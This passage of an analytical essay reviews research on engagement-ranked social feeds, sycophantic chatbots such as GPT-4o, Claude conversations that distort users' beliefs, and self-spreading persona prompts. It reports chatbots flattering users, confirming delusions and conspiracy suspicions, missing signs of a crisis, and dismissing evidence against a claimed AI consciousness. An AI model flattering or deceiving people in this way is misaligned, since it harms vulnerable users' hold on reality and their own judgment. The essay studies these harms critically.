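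The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their own political opponents (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so users' behaviour favoured a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less.

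Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A better measure of what users want would therefore make the feed more pleasant for them, but not necessarily better for their opponents or for a society in which the two sides have to cooperate. The result is tentative because each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from.

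People's behaviour may differ from their wishes because they respond to what annoys them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts these users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

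Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet the code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. People who keep arguing with posts they dislike may therefore be shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

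### How much comes from the viewer

Some people look for extreme material without any help from an algorithm. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of users' own preferences from that of YouTube's recommendations. They took the viewing histories of real Americans and had four bots (automated accounts) watch the first 60 videos from each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Of the other three, one followed the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

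On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results are evidence against the popular claim that YouTube now steadily pushes ordinary viewers towards extremism. They don't rule out that the earlier system did, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed to have cut the watch time of borderline and misleading content by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also count everything a person chose to watch as that person's preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

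*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested how recommendations influence beliefs. Participants chose up to five videos in a row from real YouTube recommendations. For some, three of the four suggestions at each step matched the political side of the last video, while others got an even mix. The effects on polarisation were limited. Five videos is a very short session, but the result fits with a review, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, which concludes that online echo chambers play a smaller part than people often assume and are smaller than offline ones.

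### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta researchers ran much larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the effects of giving randomly chosen users a feed that listed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but about half as much uncivil content. After three months, their polarisation and political knowledge were no different from the control group's.

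Another team showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. A third experiment, described in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), removed all reshared posts. This reduced the amount of political news people saw but didn't change polarisation.

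People who got the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer. If only one platform gives up engagement ranking, it may therefore lose users to its rivals without greatly reducing those users' total exposure to such ranking.

Meta changed the control group's feed in the middle of the experiments, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ordinary Facebook feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election. The two studies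 define "untrustworthy" differently and don't cover exactly the same months, but a good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

The emergency changes may have made the algorithmic feed less harmful than usual, which could also have hidden an effect on attitudes. They are less likely to explain why none of the three quite different changes to the feed affected attitudes.

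### Moving hostile posts up and down

Ranking posts by date changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how much antidemocratic and hostile political content people saw, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another's.

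People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of change in American public opinion. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey. The experiment did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

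In a 2024 preprint of the study, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. If that holds on a larger scale, a platform could reduce hostility with little loss of revenue, and competition would not force it to keep hostile posts near the top. But a study of this size could miss a 1% or 2% drop in engagement, which a large platform would notice in its revenue.

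### Switching an algorithm on

Most people in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years before researchers switched it off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure how switching the algorithm on affected them.

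| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
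| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching X's feed algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected which party users supported or how they felt about the other party. The effects on opinions were small, about 0.1 standard deviations, although one of the researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that people have been using such feeds for years, not weeks.

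The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users switched back to the chronological feed. The earlier experiments could therefore have found no effect from removing an algorithm even if it had already influenced users. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 participants had started with that feed.

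It is unclear how much of the shift to the right came from users' demand. The algorithm favoured posts that attracted engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on what a platform's owner prefers. An owner who tilts a feed for political reasons would pose a different danger from the one considered here, because he has an aim of his own. A TikTok audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, shows how researchers can try to separate users' demand from an owner's preferences. It modelled the recommendations that views, likes and similar figures alone would produce, then compared them with what test accounts saw.

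### A platform without a ranking algorithm

Some of the harm may occur even without a recommender. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple platform whose users were language models, each with its own character sketch. The users could only post, repost and follow one another. Echo chambers still formed, a small elite got most of the attention, and users with extreme political views had more influence than others. They then tested six remedies, including hiding the number of likes and favouring posts that appeal to both sides. The improvements were modest at best, and some remedies reduced one problem but worsened another.

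If real platforms work the same way, ranking for engagement intensifies a process that users would start without it, through what they repost and whom they follow. That would still be selection by demand, but a better algorithm would not be enough to stop it. The simulation is weak evidence about people, however, because language models are trained on human writing, including arguments on social media, and may be imitating that writing. It is mainly useful for choosing which remedies to test in the field. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats simulated users as an inexpensive way to compare remedies before testing them on people.

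### From changed feeds to catastrophe

Recommender systems provide good evidence for the first two steps of the argument about demand. Customers' behaviour can favour a trait they say they don't want, and firms have built that trait into products with billions of users. The systems have large, well-established effects on what people see, but their effects on beliefs range from nothing measurable to about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

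The experiments may underestimate the total effect because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people, while politicians, journalists and everyone else continue to write for the usual algorithm. If engagement ranking has led people to post more angrily, the control and treatment groups both read the angrier posts. Comparing the two groups can't detect an effect that reaches everyone, and would miss much of a collective trap for the same reason. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities. Until they do, its size is unknown, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the effect is large.

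A feed that changes few votes can decide a very close election. Suppose one voter in five uses a feed that leads one in fifty of those users to switch from one candidate to the other. Only 0.4% of all votes change, but the gap between the candidates moves by 0.8 percentage points. Voters can still choose differently at the next election. Humanity would lose its ability to steer its future only if feeds also damaged what people need to correct bad choices, such as reliable news, fair elections or a willingness to accept defeat. The experiments covered some of these, and removing reshared posts did not detectably change trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence.

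Firms have a mixed record of correcting themselves. YouTube dealt with misleading thumbnails because it could see in its own figures that viewers were leaving the videos. Facebook's emergency changes of 2020 worked, but they protected the public more than the company. Meta withdrew them, which it could do without anyone else's approval. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said it did so for the sake of growth.

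Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a feed has become more harmful. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each did. Since 2022, Facebook has not updated the data that Bagchi and colleagues used. X and Reddit have restricted researchers' access to their data. Browser extensions let Piccardi and colleagues work without a platform's permission, but only with users who agreed to install them and to read X on a computer.

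## Evidence from chatbots in use

Chatbots have had less time than recommender systems to change people, but their makers have left a fuller record of their reasons for building them as they did. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time and the next six months, OpenAI and its customers repeatedly tried to take the product in different directions.

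### The update of April 2025

The flattering update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval therefore gained influence over the model, even though nobody had decided to make it more flattering.

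*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose a version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers built many candidates, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users. People preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the team's impressions against HH's good test results. It released HH and later called this the wrong decision.

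Demand determined the release decision only because managers gave more weight to what the test users liked than to a warning they had received.

The public reacted differently from the test users. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and its most vocal customers immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The typical user may still have liked HH, since the complaints came from people who post about chatbots. In this case, a loud minority and the company's own embarrassment influenced OpenAI more than the preference measured in the A/B test.

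The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back no further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the sycophancy that the company had publicly disowned therefore remained in the product, because it came with improvements that the company and its users wanted.

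The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these crises might have happened anyway, and a list of cases can't show how often the chatbot caused one. OpenAI couldn't have said either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

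In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Like the later ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiment, measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that people come to regret.

### Removal, protest and retirement

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. OpenAI removed the old model for most users the same day, without warning. Customers had not asked for this. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes some people who had lost a tool their work depended on and others who felt they had lost a companion. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday,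 Altman had promised to bring the model back and called its sudden removal a mistake.

The company met the demand of a particular group of customers. It later attributed the decision to feedback from some of its paying subscribers, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI could still override those subscribers' choice of model. Wu recounts that in September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation.

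In October, commercial pressure pushed the other way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly". The company also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which it had forbidden developers to offer in 2021 after watching people become dependent on Replika, a companion app built on its technology. In the same period, however, it made the chatbot suggest breaks during long sessions and introduced alerts for parents whose children mention plans to harm themselves.

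On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Low demand made the company's decision easier. But the figure understates how much people wanted the model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and users had to select it. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o was retired, but some of the traits its customers liked passed to its successors. This is the indirect inheritance that Hendrycks described, and it makes a model's retirement poor evidence that its traits are gone.

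### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. One user wrote that they didn't care whether the new model was smarter, since plenty of smart people are unpleasant. Posts that described being forced to switch were more likely to mention users' rights. This association is weak evidence about causes, because someone who feels coerced will naturally talk about rights.

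Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and used a language model to classify them. About 23,000 posts contained an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some contained two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
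| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

These are the views of committed campaigners, who wrote about ten posts each, so we can't assume they are typical of ChatGPT's customers. But they show that people wanted the model for more than flattery. For example, a writer who has spent a year learning to work with one assistant has a good reason to object when it is no longer available.

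Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February, but unlike in August, OpenAI did not give in. By then it had given two weeks' notice, most customers had moved to GPT-5.2, and the replacement had gained some of the qualities people liked in GPT-4o. As Hendrycks had predicted, emotional reliance on an AI led people to resist its removal, and they delayed it by about six months. That delay is well short of lock-in. However, OpenAI could end access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it controlled the servers the model ran on, and nobody can do the same with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

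The campaigners often said that newer models lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini five times each through 14 scripted, ten-turn conversations with people in distress or seeking companionship. An automated tool scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored practically the same on empathy, at 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored higher on recognizing a crisis (9.20, against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but lower on avoiding harmful or overreaching advice (9.28, against 9.70).

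The most serious failure does not show in the average scores. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. If these scores are right, customers campaigned for a model that was worse at recognising a crisis. They had little chance of judging this, because people in a crisis are badly placed to notice that a chatbot has missed it.

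The study is weaker evidence that the campaigners were wrong about empathy. All three models scored close to 9, so the scale left little room for differences. The first author's company sells the scoring tool, and no clinicians checked the results. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the GPT-5 model that first replaced GPT-4o.

### Conversations that weaken judgment

Most users never join a campaign, so their conversations are a better guide to ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people "situationally disempowered", meaning that their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values.

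Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It could persuade them to rank economic growth above nature even though they care more about nature, which distorts their value judgment. Or it could write a public comment that they submit although it doesn't express their view, which distorts their action. Under this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because of satellite navigation is not disempowered.

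It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's potential to have these effects. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Potential for distorted beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion. For distorted value judgments or actions, it was severe if the user had handed over moral judgment, or decisions in many areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted.

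| What may be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why its figure for actions is slightly higher than the rate of severe cases. That column probably misses many cases, because people who regret following advice may never go back to the chatbot to mention it. The ratings are also rough. They were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error is enough to count a "moderate" conversation as "severe".

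If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it agreed with suspicions users already had, for instance that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Users then built on its agreement and asked for more, so in most of these conversations the belief grew more elaborate. People also asked Claude to judge their partners or write their messages word for word, and usually accepted the result. Anthropic's summary of the research stresses that users gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Selection by demand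 would favour this pattern, since the customer asks for the harmful service and gets it.

### Whether users approve

Training on user ratings could make these conversations more common if users liked them. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

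Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, but stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. This suggests that customers penalize a product for harm they come to regret and reward it for harm they never discover, though the contrast is partly a result of the method. A typical sign that users had acted against their values was an expression of regret, and people who express regret are likely to be unhappy with the conversation. A typical sign of a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is likely to come from someone pleased with the conversation.

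The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so somebody may give a thumbs-up for an hour of patient attention and not for the false belief that came with it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The data therefore show that people like these conversations, but not that they prefer them to a good alternative.

A further test examined whether users' approval of disempowering answers is likely to carry over into the finished model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. A preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best from larger and larger sets. If it had favoured disempowering answers, their share among the winners would have risen as the sets grew, but the share hardly changed. Anthropic's standards had apparently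 offset the effect of users' approval without reversing it. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model used to classify the answers sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently.

### Why the rate rose

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued for months instead of jumping when the models came out, so the models don't fully explain it.

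People talked about personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. More users appeared vulnerable, perhaps because users had become more willing to confide in Claude or because more vulnerable people had started giving ratings. Better models alone could have raised the rate, because when fewer users complain about wrong answers, other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell by the end of the period. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that demand had made Claude worse.

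They also suggest how these private harms could become a public one. People will compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with independent AI. If workers who let an assistant make their decisions get more done, they may win out, and a growing share of important work will express values that no person involved really holds. On this argument, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could start with today's products. But the data come from single conversations and don't show who gets ahead at work.

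### Texts that users copy from chat to chat

In 2025, some users began spreading chatbot personas. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a pattern found across hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. A user would announce that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a particular persona, and the two would then post long manifestos together about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Many users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chat, and "spores", longer files that preserve a specific persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

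Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025 and a surge at the beginning of April. They nearly always started with GPT-4o. The timing points more to the late March update than to HH, the notorious April update, which OpenAI withdrew before going back to the March version. Activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but new cases continued to appear.

The same vocabulary appears in other sources. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had put online, which found dozens of delusional exchanges full of codexes, spirals and sigils. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that belief in a conscious or "emerging" AI recurs across its cases. One user gave the chatbot articles and friends' accounts as evidence against this belief, and the chatbot dismissed them. Neither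 source shows how common such conversations are.

Seeds clearly meet two of Lewontin's three conditions for selection. They vary, because people write and adapt their own. They also pass on their traits at least some of the time. About half of the few that Lopez tried produced a persona of the right kind, even with GPT-5. The third condition concerns fitness, and nobody has measured how many new users each seed reaches or whether the wording makes a difference, so the seeds could simply be a fashion.

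A reader of Lopez's essay objected that comparing the texts to parasites ignores people's reasons for sharing them. The reader argued that users who believe a conscious being is asking for help pass on its words much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez answered that the personas also make their users feel important, and that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy to carry it. The objection is right that any prediction of which texts will spread has to explain why people choose to share them. It also makes the case more relevant to the claim about demand, because those choices determine which texts spread.

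Lopez left open whether the personas act on goals of their own. If they do, the case falls outside that claim. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona can be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads in ways that harm its users. The harm a text can do should then depend on how it spreads. A text that depends on a long relationship needs a user who can still function, whereas one that spreads through public posts or the training data of later models can do more damage and still spread. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that distinct variants, each suited to one route, would appear within about a year. If the texts still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

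In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers evolved texts to spread among AI agents. The successful texts often referred to resonance, persistence and a coming "convergence", which sounds a lot like the Reddit manifestos. Such language may spread well, or language models may just produce it readily. The researchers picked out the themes by hand. The experiment also tested only copying between AI agents, so it can't show what human users prefer to share.

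### Attachment to general-purpose assistants

People form close relationships with ordinary assistants as well as with companion apps. In the December 2025 data, Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations with Claude. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Nearly all of them were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented.

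According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of its users after the release of GPT-5, which would have been about 1.2 million people at the time. Reported rates are far higher for companion chatbots. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users called the chatbot their partner. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because they measure different things and the Replika users had sought out a companion.

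Attachment may make other harms more likely, although it is not a harm in itself. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a warm AI had no measurable effect on emotional health. But among Claude conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more attached users were more likely to contain signs that beliefs or actions had actually been distorted. Attachment may not be the cause, since lonely or distressed people may be prone to both attachment and distortion.

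### Whether newer models flatter less

Some companies' newer models flatter users less than their older ones, the opposite of what should happen if customers' approval steadily selected for flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports results from Spiral-Bench, a test in which one language model plays a user, sometimes a delusional one, in a 20-turn conversation with another. In tests from the summer of 2025, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and more willing to disagree. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. It adds that less flattery won't be enough to prevent disempowerment, since users can hand over their judgment to an assistant that doesn't flatter them.

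In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear trend across the industry, but every model they tested raised more points in favour of what a user was inclined to do than against it. Even if the slight rise in their data is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as flattering as their deliberately sycophantic chatbot.

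*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models from that year, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations designed to distinguish flattery from appropriate empathy. The models were still often sycophantic but seldom cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, so a firm could easily make its assistant less flattering. However, seven of the eight also became significantly colder, failing more often to give support where it was appropriate. Customers complained that GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI responded by making its successors warmer.

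## How harmful products have been stopped before

Customer demand for a harmful product can cause a catastrophe only if nobody stops the product in time. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals all sold well for decades before governments restricted them. These cases are famous partly because people did act, so they make it seem more likely than it is that a harmful product will be stopped. Governments have had strong evidence of global warming for decades, yet the world still burns enormous amounts of coal and oil.

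| Product | First strong evidence of harm | First effective limits | Near-elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1960s and 1970s, in rich countries | Not achieved |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 for factory workers, 1960s and 1970s for the public | 1970s | 2021 |
| CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | 1978 for American spray cans, 1989 internationally | 2010 |

### Cigarettes

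In 1950, British and American researchers compared patients with and without lung cancer and found more heavy smokers among those who had it. American tobacco companies responded in 1954 with newspaper advertisements that questioned the evidence and promised more research. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11% in the early 2020s.

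Tobacco killed roughly 100 million people worldwide in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization estimates that it still kills more than seven million a year. By death toll alone, cigarettes are arguably a catastrophe that nobody intended, sustained by customer demand and companies' pursuit of revenue. But smoking never took away humanity's ability to control its own future, and many countries have used that ability to reduce smoking.

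One attempt to reduce the harm from cigarettes failed because it relied on a proxy, the tar readings from a smoking machine. Smokers who worried about their health switched to "light" cigarettes, which produced low readings, often because tiny holes in the filter let in air. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, so they took in about as much tar as before.

### Leaded petrol

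Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped for about a year, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, companies with a stake in the product paid for most of the research on its safety. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

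The United States began to limit leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

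Lead also damages the brain, especially in children. In 2022, the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points. Americans got rid of the product even though it had made the population as a whole slightly worse at thinking. The victims did not have to notice the damage themselves, because a few scientists could measure lead in blood and teeth. This is encouraging for AI, although a loss of two or three IQ points is small compared with the loss of judgment in the worst scenarios.

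### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. They could recognise the change because their research station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s.

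Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and other countries by 2010. The thinner ozone layer caused extra skin cancers in the meantime, though far fewer than continued growth in CFCs would have caused. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

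In all three cases, scientists could measure the harm, fairly few companies made the product, and governments could act. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Substitutes are much of the reason that the use of leaded fuel and CFCs fell faster than smoking. Drivers wanted a smooth engine and households wanted a cold refrigerator, and other products could provide these without lead or CFCs. Smokers want the nicotine itself, and they still buy cigarettes more than 75 years after the first strong evidence of harm.

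Something harmful is easier to remove from a useful product when customers don't enjoy it. Wrong answers from a cheap assistant are like lead in petrol, and buyers will switch to an assistant that is just as cheap and more accurate. Flattery is harder to remove because customers enjoy it, as smokers enjoy nicotine.

### Social media in court

Critics call social media companies' recent legal defeats the industry's "Big Tobacco moment", according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the law thousands of times and set a penalty of $375 million. In August, the judge added $567 million and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In a separate case that March, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube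 liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

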